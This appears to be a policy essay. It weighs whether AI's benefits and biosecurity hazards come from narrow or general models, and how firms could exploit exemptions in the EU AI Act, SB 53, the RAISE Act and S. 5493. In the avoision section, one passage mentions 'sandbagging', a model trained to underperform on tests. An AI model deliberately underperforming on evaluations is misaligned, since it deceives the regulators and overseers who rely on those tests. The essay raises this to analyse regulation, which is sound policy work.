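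## Whether benefits and dangers lie in narrow or general models

The sponsors of both superintelligence bills, like most people who write exemptions for narrow tools, expect medicine and science to keep most of AI's benefits. They can be right only if those benefits come from systems without general abilities. Weather forecasting supports that assumption, but medical advice mostly contradicts it. Exemptions for narrow AI also depend on narrow systems being fairly safe, which may not be true of some biology models.

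### How small the scientific models are

Specialised scientific models need far less compute than leading general ones. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by the research group Epoch AI, covers 1,196 biology models released since September 2024. The few with a compute estimate took between 10^17 and 10^24 operations to train. The largest runs used about a hundredth as much compute as those of frontier models.

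| Model | What it does | Training compute (operations) | Share of the California threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast (2023) | Forecasts the weather | At most 2 × 10^22 | 0.02% |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (2023) | Analyses and designs proteins | 6 × 10^23 | 0.6% |
| ESM3, largest version (2024) | Designs proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | 1.1% |
| Evo 2, largest version (2025) | Analyses and generates DNA | About 2.2 × 10^24 | 2.2% |

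The GraphCast figure is an upper limit because it assumes that the 32 chips Google DeepMind used ran at full speed throughout about four weeks of training. The Evo 2 figure is a rough estimate that applies the rule of six operations per parameter per token to the 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion tokens of DNA that *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports. Models that predict one property, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, are smaller still. Epoch AI finds that the top models of this kind use about a tenth as much compute as the top protein language models. Public figures are scarcer for models that search for new materials, but these usually have far fewer parameters than a language model.

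All four models in the table are below both the EU's threshold for systemic risk and California's threshold, so a compute threshold can exempt today's scientific models without mentioning science. The lower limit in the draft treaty on superintelligence would cover both ESM3 and Evo 2. Epoch AI estimates that compute for the top protein language models has recently grown 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, the largest would reach California's threshold around 2028, though a shortage of good biological data may slow that growth before then.

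### What narrow systems have delivered

Hurricane forecasting is probably the clearest success. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes a model that can give an extra day of warning. The company has now released it openly. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, as of early September 2026, the model had predicted storm tracks better than any other publicly available model in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific. The model also beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30 percent at five days.

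In October, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would hit southeastern Louisiana. From the start, DeepMind's model predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, NPR). The averages over a season are strong evidence of the model's accuracy, though one storm proves little. The model doesn't need to be able to write, program or plan, so an exemption for narrow AI would preserve almost all of this benefit.

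Drug discovery is a less certain example. On 9 September Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received rentosertib in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company seeks approval. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The company used one program to pick the protein to target and another to design the molecule. Human trials began before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so today's general models contributed little to the discovery.

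Nobody knows yet whether rentosertib works well enough to be approved. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Most of the time between finding a promising molecule and licensing a drug goes into trials, and better design software, whether narrow or general, shortens those only a little.

### General models against medical tools

Doctors now use both general chatbots and products made for medicine. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes two studies from mid-2026 that reached opposite conclusions about which are better. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, compared two medical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. AI models marked the answers to 500 questions from two public benchmarks. Three physicians rated each answer to another 100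 questions, based on doctors' real queries, without knowing which system had produced it.

The general models outscored the medical tools in all three comparisons. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4 percent on questions from the US medical licensing exam, compared with 89.6 percent for OpenEvidence and 88.4 percent for UpToDate. On realistic health conversations, GPT scored 88.0 percent and the two medical products scored just over 60 percent.

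Peer reviewers objected that the general models had probably seen the benchmark answers in training. That objection doesn't apply to the doctors' queries, which make the result more convincing. However, Oermann's group has not published the full set of queries. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. Oermann replied that the researchers had disclosed their interests as the journal required.

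OpenEvidence did best in the other study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). In it, 149 physicians compared pairs of unlabelled answers to questions in their own specialty, drawn from 620 that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. The scores below are the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost.

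| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

OpenEvidence ran the survey, and only 149 of the 12,000 doctors it emailed completed the evaluation. The questions may also have favored its product, since they came from the product's users. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy shrank to 14.1 points on questions from an outside benchmark. Every system also scored better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83 percent of its comparisons. The two studies don't settle which kind of product gives doctors better answers.

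General models tend to do better in wider benchmarks. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models and found that general ones consistently beat medical ones, although the medical models did well for their size. But in simulated cases, experts gave *GastroGPT*, a customised gastroenterology model, 8.3 out of 10 and the general models between 5.6 and 7.8. These comparisons don't separate the effect of specialisation from differences in model size and age. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most medical models failed to beat several general ones, but the paper notes this same limitation and warns against concluding that medical training is useless.

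A fairer test compares a medical model with the general model it came from, as *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) did using questions about biomedical articles. Google's MedGemma scored about the same as its parent model, Gemma 3, and only one pair of models in the test differed significantly. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports, however, that MedGemma beat much larger general models on medical images, and that its small version cost 500 times less to run than the most expensive competitor. Specialisation therefore seems to help most with medical images and cost, and least with open-ended questions in ordinary language.

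### Why specialised products contain general models

The dispute over the scores matters less for exemptions because many of the specialised products are general models with something added. A doctor's question might combine an abbreviated patient note, a dose calculation and a request for a plain explanation to give the family. A model trained only on medical journals would do most of this poorly, so developers start with one that already handles language and reasoning.

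Starting with a general model is also much cheaper. Google trained the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on 14 trillion tokens, which would take about 2.3 × 10^24 operations and cost about $3.2 million at the chip prices assumed earlier. Training it further on, say, 10 billion tokens of medical text would take 1.6 × 10^21 operations and cost about $2,300. A developer can spend even less by leaving the model unchanged and instead giving it written instructions and connecting it to a library of medical papers.

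Added medical training does not make a general model narrow. MedGemma lost only a little of Gemma 3's general ability. Similarly, Feng and colleagues interpret their result to mean that OpenEvidence's advantage shows the value of customisation, and that general models could serve the same purpose.

AI for mathematics has moved from specialised systems to general ones. In 2024 two specialised DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A year later, general language models from DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard. In November 2026 a version of Claude, which also writes software and answers medical questions, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Someone might still build an equally good system that does only mathematics, but the leading companies have had more success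 with general models.

Researchers also use general models for much of the routine work of science. For its survey of biology models, Epoch AI used one general model to sift about 34,000 papers and another to extract the details. It manually reviewed only 72 of the 1,196 biology models in full. Even in a field with excellent narrow models, researchers would lose something if they had to do without general ones.

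### Narrow biology models with serious hazards

Biosecurity researchers worry that biological design models will let people cause harm with less expertise and less trial and error. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divided a biological attack into seven broad stages and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier.

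That was their own assessment, not based on experiments. They cite *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) for the opposite view, that present biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. Anyone planning an attack would still need materials and laboratory skill, which no protein model supplies. The two sides disagree about how large the danger is, but the danger is large enough for the law to require some testing before release.

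Few developers do such testing now. In Epoch AI's survey, 2.5 percent of the models had a documented risk assessment. Of the frontier language models, 95 percent had safeguards, compared with only 1.4 percent of the rest. Many of the rest are probably harmless, so the 1.4 percent figure overstates the problem, but it still shows that safety practices have developed mainly around general models.

#### EU and state law

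The EU's duties for systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models. Under the Commission's guidelines, one criterion for such a model is that it can generate language, images or video. ESM3 generates proteins instead, so Qureshi and colleagues conclude that it appears to fall outside these duties. The Act itself is less clear, because it requires a general-purpose model to display "significant generality" but does not define the term. A model that performs many different tasks within biology might qualify. Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk, also includes biological sequences as a type of input and output.

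Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission designate ESM3 under a broader reading of the Act and drop or loosen the language condition in its guidelines. They also propose an amendment to let the Commission designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. Changing the guidelines would be quickest, because the Commission can do it alone.

But removing the language condition would not be enough. The smallest version of ESM3, the only one anyone can download, has 1.4 billion parameters. Training it once on the full 771 billion tokens would take about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, far below the guidelines' figure of 10^23. Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 operations to this version, but that figure belongs to the largest one. The revised guidelines would therefore cover the largest version, which EvolutionaryScale offers only through an interface with safety filters,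 and miss the freely available one. The Commission would also need a lower compute figure for biology, or a test of what a model can do. Even then, the research exemption might apply to many such models, since universities build most of the documented ones.

California's SB 53 includes help with biological weapons in its definition of catastrophic risk, as *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) notes. However, the law covers that risk only in frontier models, and the biology model Evo 2 is far below the compute threshold that California and New York share. SB 53's definition of a frontier model also requires that it was designed for "generality of output", so a much larger biology model might still fall outside the law.

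#### The lower threshold of 2023

President Biden's 2023 executive order covered narrow models better than a general compute threshold alone would. It set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that xTrimoPGLM-100B exceeded the lower threshold by a factor of six, and that over a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California and New York kept the 10^26 threshold but left out the one for biological models.

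Because of the word "primarily", a general model trained with 10^25 operations could have been exempt even if it contained more biological knowledge than a smaller model that had to report. A general model of that size is typically trained on around 10 trillion tokens, so its data could include all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences and still be mostly ordinary text. The small version of ESM3 would also have been exempt.

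Compute may be the wrong measure for biology, since Epoch AI thinks progress there depends more on the amount and quality of data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a proposal for "Biosecurity Data Levels", under which datasets with more potential for misuse through AI would have stricter access controls, while most biological data would stay open.

Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, provides some evidence that leaving out dangerous data could limit a model's harmful abilities while preserving useful ones. Brixi and colleagues trained it without data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The model performed poorly on those viruses, as intended, but did well on many other tasks, including judging which variants of a human breast cancer gene are harmful. The protection is incomplete because Evo 2's weights are public, so others can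 train it further, and Epoch AI warns that this can restore abilities a developer has left out. Controls on the excluded data would make such retraining harder.

### How much an exemption for narrow AI would keep

Nobody has measured what share of AI's benefits comes from narrow systems. The table gives a rough judgment for a strict exemption, which would allow only models trained from the start for one field.

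| Field | Source of the best results | What a strict exemption would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting | Models trained on weather data | Nearly all |
| Protein structure and design | Biology models | Most, unless their hazards disqualify them |
| Medical imaging | Small specialised models, some adapted from general ones | Much |
| Answers to doctors' and patients' questions | General models and products built on them | Little |
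| Mathematics | General models | Little |
| Programming and office work | General models | Almost nothing |

A strict exemption might keep between a third and two thirds of AI's present benefits in science and medicine together. Across all uses of AI, the share is probably well below a third, because programming, writing and everyday questions make up much of the total. These are guesses, and they depend heavily on how one compares an extra day of hurricane warning with a small convenience for millions of office workers.

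The share would be much higher if the exemption also let companies adapt existing general models. Hospitals could then keep nearly all of today's medical products. But a hospital using a 2026 model in 2031 would lack five years of improvements, and the loss would be greatest in fields where general models now lead.

The medical part of the estimate is especially uncertain because most studies grade answers rather than follow patients. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that there is "insufficient evidence" to claim that any of these systems will improve patients' outcomes. If she is right, patients might lose less from a strict exemption than the benchmark scores suggest. A trial could give some clinics a general assistant, some a medical one and some neither, then count missed diagnoses and deaths. This would narrow the range of the estimate far more than another set of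 exam questions.

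## How a general-purpose model could be fitted into an exemption

Much of AI's useful work in medicine and science is done with general-purpose models, so a company that sells one can plausibly present it as a medical or scientific tool. Under the laws now in force, that label could postpone some of the company's duties for a leading model and remove a few, but it would not remove them all. The provisions that allow this are mostly the EU's rules on unreleased models and American definitions that do not look like exemptions.

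### Conduct between avoidance and evasion

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) looks for opportunities for "avoision" in the EU AI Act. Avoision means complying with the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. It lies between avoidance, which is lawfully arranging one's affairs to escape a rule, and evasion, which is breaking the rule.

To be included, a manoeuvre had to comply with the letter of the Act, go against its intent and bring the company some economic gain. The manoeuvres were then sorted by the part of the Act a company would exploit.

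| Part of the Act | Possible manoeuvre | Precedent from another field |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A person outside the EU reads a model's output and sends only their own decision to the EU | Seed producers altered crops with radiation and chemicals, so that the law did not count them as genetically modified |
| Exemptions | A company relabels commercial work as research, or releases a model that is open in name only | Japan's "scientific" whaling; US patent defendants who called profitable work experimental |
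| Categories with lighter duties | A company presents an education product as a general-purpose model | Chrysler designed a 2001 car so that US environmental rules classed it as a light truck |

The seed producers and Chrysler got what they wanted, but Japan and the patent defendants lost in court. Courts may find it easier to reject a false claim of purpose than to stretch a technical definition. Japan, though, had already been whaling for years before the court ruled against it.

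A company could claim the research exemption and keep its findings secret, so that the public learned nothing from the research. It could also use research posts to keep scientists away from start-ups, and patents to keep rivals out of a field, then give up the exemption once it could easily afford to comply with the full rules. Yew and colleagues also expect exempt research to "leak" into products, because the same team often works on both. A company might deliberately ignore the use of a research project's dataset in a commercial one.

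It would be hard to prevent secrecy under the exemption. Yew and colleagues cite scholars who think that anyone who claims it should publish the results. Article 2(6) contains no such condition, and Wernick and Meding argue that uploading a model can end the exemption. If legislators required openness while uploading could still end the exemption, scientists might have to publish a model to qualify and then lose the exemption for doing so. Requiring scientists to publish only their findings would avoid this problem.

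One misuse of the open-source exemption is "open-washing", in which a company calls a model open but withholds documentation or restricts access. When the paper appeared in June 2025, the Act did not define a free and open-source licence. The Commission's guidelines, published later that year, rule out most restrictive licences, but a company could still publish a model that few others can afford to run, or leave out the safety filters that a European business would need. Yew and colleagues also worry that large companies will give models away to weaken competitors. Such models would really be open, so competition law seems a better remedy than a narrower exemption.

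Some of the other manoeuvres are less convincing. The Act's definition of an AI system expressly includes systems that generate recommendations. This weakens Yew and colleagues' suggestion that a company could add a human decision-maker and argue that its product, which now only gives advice, is no longer an AI system. They also discuss "sandbagging", in which a developer trains a model to underperform on tests, and compare it with Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests. Volkswagen broke the law, so the comparison falls outside their own definition of avoision.

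The paper analyses legal text and does not count cases of avoision. Yew and colleagues found little documentation of it under the Act, because companies were still working out how to respond, and they accept that court rulings could make some of the manoeuvres implausible. Their economic reasoning fits small companies better than large ones. They cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17 percent to development costs. Costs like these might keep a start-up from launching a product, but a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a model would care more about delay, secrecy and liability.

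### A biomedical assistant under four laws

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue and staff in California, New York and the EU trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations. That is twice the California and New York threshold and 20 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The company connects the model to biomedical databases, instructs it to answer only questions about biology and medicine, and calls the result a research assistant. The underlying model can still write software and find security flaws.

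The company gives the assistant to its own biologists, then to university partners. It later publishes the weights, and then sells the assistant to hospitals. The table shows the company's best claim to an exemption at each stage. The last column is based on the sponsors' summary of S. 5493, the American bill to ban superintelligence, and treats the bill as if Congress had passed it.

| Stage | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | S. 5493 |
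|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Research or development, Articles 2(6) and 2(8). Succeeds during testing; doubtful once staff rely on the assistant, which is then in service | No research exemption. The duties on internal use apply | No exemption for companies. The duties apply if the model operates in New York | No exemption. The ban covers internal deployment |
| University partners | Research, Article 2(6). Probably fails, because the company did not develop the model solely for science | Not "deployed", because the partners are evaluating it. Succeeds only if that is their main purpose | Same claim and result as in California. The university exemption does not cover the company | No exemption. The universities might also possess a banned system |
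| Open weights | Open-source model, Articles 53(2) and 54(6). Fails because the model has systemic risk | No exemption. "Deploy" includes release for copying and modification | As in California | No exemption. Publication would probably count as deployment |
| Hospitals | Not a medical device, so not high-risk. Can succeed for literature searches; fails if the company offers it for diagnosis. The model's own duties remain | No health exemption. The model's duties remain | As in California | No health exemption |

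Under S. 5493, the company could argue only that its model lacks the banned traits. That argument would probably fail if the model can break into computers or help design a toxin.

While the model is in-house, the company benefits most in the EU, where Article 2(8) sets no time limit, so the company could describe its work as testing for years. In New York, the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. If the company kept the model away from its New York staff and computers, it would have no obligations under the act for that model until release.

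At the university stage, the opening in the American laws comes from how they define "deploy". Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company does not "deploy" a model if it gives outsiders access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it. New York uses the same words. A university is evaluating the assistant if it measures how often the assistant invents references, but not if it uses the assistant to choose drug targets. The company could still call the drug project an evaluation by pointing to the error reports it receives. The "primary" purpose test is also looser than the EU's "sole" purpose test.

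If that claim succeeds, the company does not yet have to publish a transparency report on the model. The partners' work is not clearly internal use either, so the company might leave it out of the quarterly summaries it sends to the state. Its safety framework and the duty to report incidents would still apply. Companies should be able to bring in outside testers before they publish anything, and the clause allows this. Limiting the number of users or the length of the trial would preserve that purpose and make the clause harder to abuse.

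New York's university exemption covers accredited institutions in the state only "to the extent" that they conduct academic research "regarding artificial intelligence models". A cancer study that uses the assistant is not obviously research of that kind. This could matter to a university that trained a very large biomedical model of its own, but it makes little difference to one that only uses someone else's model, because that university isn't a frontier developer.

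Once the company publishes the weights, it will be harder to present the model as both open source and solely a research tool. A licence that allowed only biomedical research would fail the EU's conditions for open source, while an unrestricted licence would undermine the claim that the model is solely for research. The White House's voluntary framework would not apply at this stage, because it exempts US open-weight models.

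At the hospital stage, the company could try the manoeuvre by having a doctor outside the EU, say in Boston, read the assistant's output and send a signed opinion to a hospital in Dublin. The company would argue that the hospital was using a doctor's judgment, not an AI system's output. Recital 22 weakens this argument by extending the Act to output that a company outside the EU intends for use in the EU. The argument would be weaker still if the doctor signed hundreds of opinions a day.

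SB 53 also exempts a frontier developer from any duty that "strictly conflicts" with its federal contract. If a federal health agency bought the assistant under a contract that forbade the company to disclose test results, the company could argue that it need not publish them. Its other duties under SB 53 would still apply, but the company and the agency would write the contract's terms without needing California's consent. The RAISE Act has no such exemption.

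In both states, the company would gain more by changing the model than by relabeling it. If it used fewer than 10^26 computing operations to distill a smaller model for hospitals, it could sell that model without a transparency report.

### Clauses meant to stop such moves

All four texts contain provisions that make exemptions harder to exploit.

| Clause | Where it appears | What it prevents | What it misses |
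|---|---|---|---|
| Override for systemic risk | EU AI Act | Using an open-source licence to shed documentation duties for a very capable model | The research exclusions, which have no such override |
| Duties based on the revenue of the developer and its affiliates | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Moving an AI laboratory into a subsidiary with little revenue | Models below the compute threshold |
| Loss of exemption on change of use | EU AI Act | Putting an exempt system to a regulated use | Changes that nobody reports or notices |
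| Notice to the regulator | EU AI Act and RAISE Act | Developing a covered model without the authorities' knowledge | Companies that consider themselves outside the law |
| Penalties for circumvention | S. 5493 | Steps that obey the letter of the ban but defeat its purpose | Uncertain, because the summary does not define circumvention |

The most serious gap in the EU's rules is that the research exemption has no override for models with systemic risk. Such a model automatically loses the open-source exemption, but no similar rule applies while it remains in development.

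The American affiliate rule adds up revenue but not computing power. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 0.8 × 10^26 operations and another continues training it with 0.6 × 10^26. The finished model exceeds the threshold, but each subsidiary could argue that it had not used enough compute itself. New York largely closes this gap by defining "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". SB 53 has no such definition, but it instructs courts to interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes, so a court could treat the two subsidiaries as one developer.

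New York also has the stronger rule on notice. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement naming its main owners. It must renew the statement every two years and whenever ownership of the model changes, so a transfer to a friendly company or institution would leave a record. The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, a small sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The attorney general can seek larger penalties for other breaches, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

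Both states handle one exemption particularly well. A developer may follow a federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's if the state has found the federal rule at least substantially equivalent. The developer must first declare that it intends to do so, and any failure to meet the federal rule then counts as a violation of state law. The exemption ends if the developer withdraws its declaration or the state withdraws its approval. The regulator therefore knows which developers are using the exemption, and none of them can escape both sets of rules.

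California's SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a substantial danger of catastrophe. Unlike the rest of the law, these protections cover any "foundation model", meaning a broadly trained model that people can adapt to many tasks, however little compute was used to train it. An employee who thought that a distilled hospital model was dangerous could therefore alert the attorney general even though the company did not have to report on it. The RAISE Act contains no equivalent protection.

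S. 5493 is the only one of the four that would directly punish attempts to get around the law. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, it would penalize anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pause or the bans. A prosecutor might need to show only that a company tried to get around the law, even if the attempt failed, whereas a regulator under the other laws must show that the company's arrangement breached a particular duty.

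### Exemptions that companies have claimed

There is still little evidence on most of these routes. Companies that rely on the EU's research exclusions file nothing, and the legal studies of those exclusions use hypothetical cases. The EU's rules on low-risk exemptions do not apply until December 2027. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, so no university has needed the law's exemption yet.

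The clearest public dispute over a label is about whether the blood pressure feature on Whoop's wristband is a wellness tool. The FDA rejected that description, then relaxed its guidance six months later. A wristband is very different from a general-purpose model, but the dispute shows that the outcome can depend heavily on current enforcement policy, even if the product stays the same.

Disputes about openness are harder to interpret. Meta's licence for Llama 4 does not meet the Commission's conditions, but advertising a model as open is not the same as claiming a legal exemption. A company relies on the exemption only if it omits the documents that other providers must prepare, and outsiders usually cannot see whether it has prepared them.

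The best-documented case among general-purpose models is Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A duty did not apply to those models because they fell below the threshold legislators had set. There is no sign that the company kept them small to avoid SB 53.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office instead of relying on the exemption for pre-release testing. California officials considered the break-in below SB 53's reporting threshold, so it did not test the law's penalties.

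The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. Four months is a short time for an investigation, so the lack of a prominent ruling on an exemption is weak evidence of how strict the AI Office will be. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish its first yearly report on safety incidents by January 2027, but the report will include only anonymised and aggregated information. New York's reports begin a year later. Neither law requires the state to count the companies that have decided they are exempt.

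### Honest researchers and small firms

A broad rule against circumvention can punish people for doing what the law encourages. Suppose a university laboratory leaves data on dangerous viruses out of a protein model so that the model will not have a banned trait. Legislators should welcome that decision, but if the law does not define "circumvent", a cautious lawyer might still warn the scientists that they risk up to 20 years in prison. A start-up that stops training at 9 × 10^25 operations to stay below a threshold is in a similar position. It may only want to avoid paperwork, but it has still built a smaller model, as compute thresholds encourage developers to do.

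Supporters of S. 5493 have reasons for wanting strict penalties. Roll Call reports that Casar said voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes endorsements from two people whom the penalties could affect, a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Their support suggests that some insiders take the danger seriously, but employees of large companies have better access to lawyers than a doctoral student does.

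California and New York protect small firms by reserving most civil penalties for large frontier developers. In SB 53, California's legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged that their models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. The EU's duties reach much smaller companies, so stricter checks there would cost small firms more. Yew and colleagues suggest that the EU consider requiring independent third-party risk assessments. That would make self-serving classifications harder, but a firm with five employees might have to pay an assessor to confirm that its document-sorting tool is harmless. Yew and colleagues also concede that exploitable loopholes sometimes lead to useful innovation.

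SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but not statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Legislators could apply the same test to claims of exemption, to separate honest mistakes from manipulation. A scientist who had written a dated research plan and wrongly concluded that a project was exempt would have to comply from then on, but would not pay a fine. A company that sold a general-purpose model to hundreds of customers as a "research tool" would struggle to show that its claim was reasonable.

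The EU could also extend its systemic-risk override to models that a company uses extensively in-house, while keeping short tests and small experiments exempt. At the chip prices assumed earlier, a training run large enough to trigger the presumption of systemic risk costs about $14 million, so the change would affect few university groups, and most small firms could keep relying on the research exemptions.
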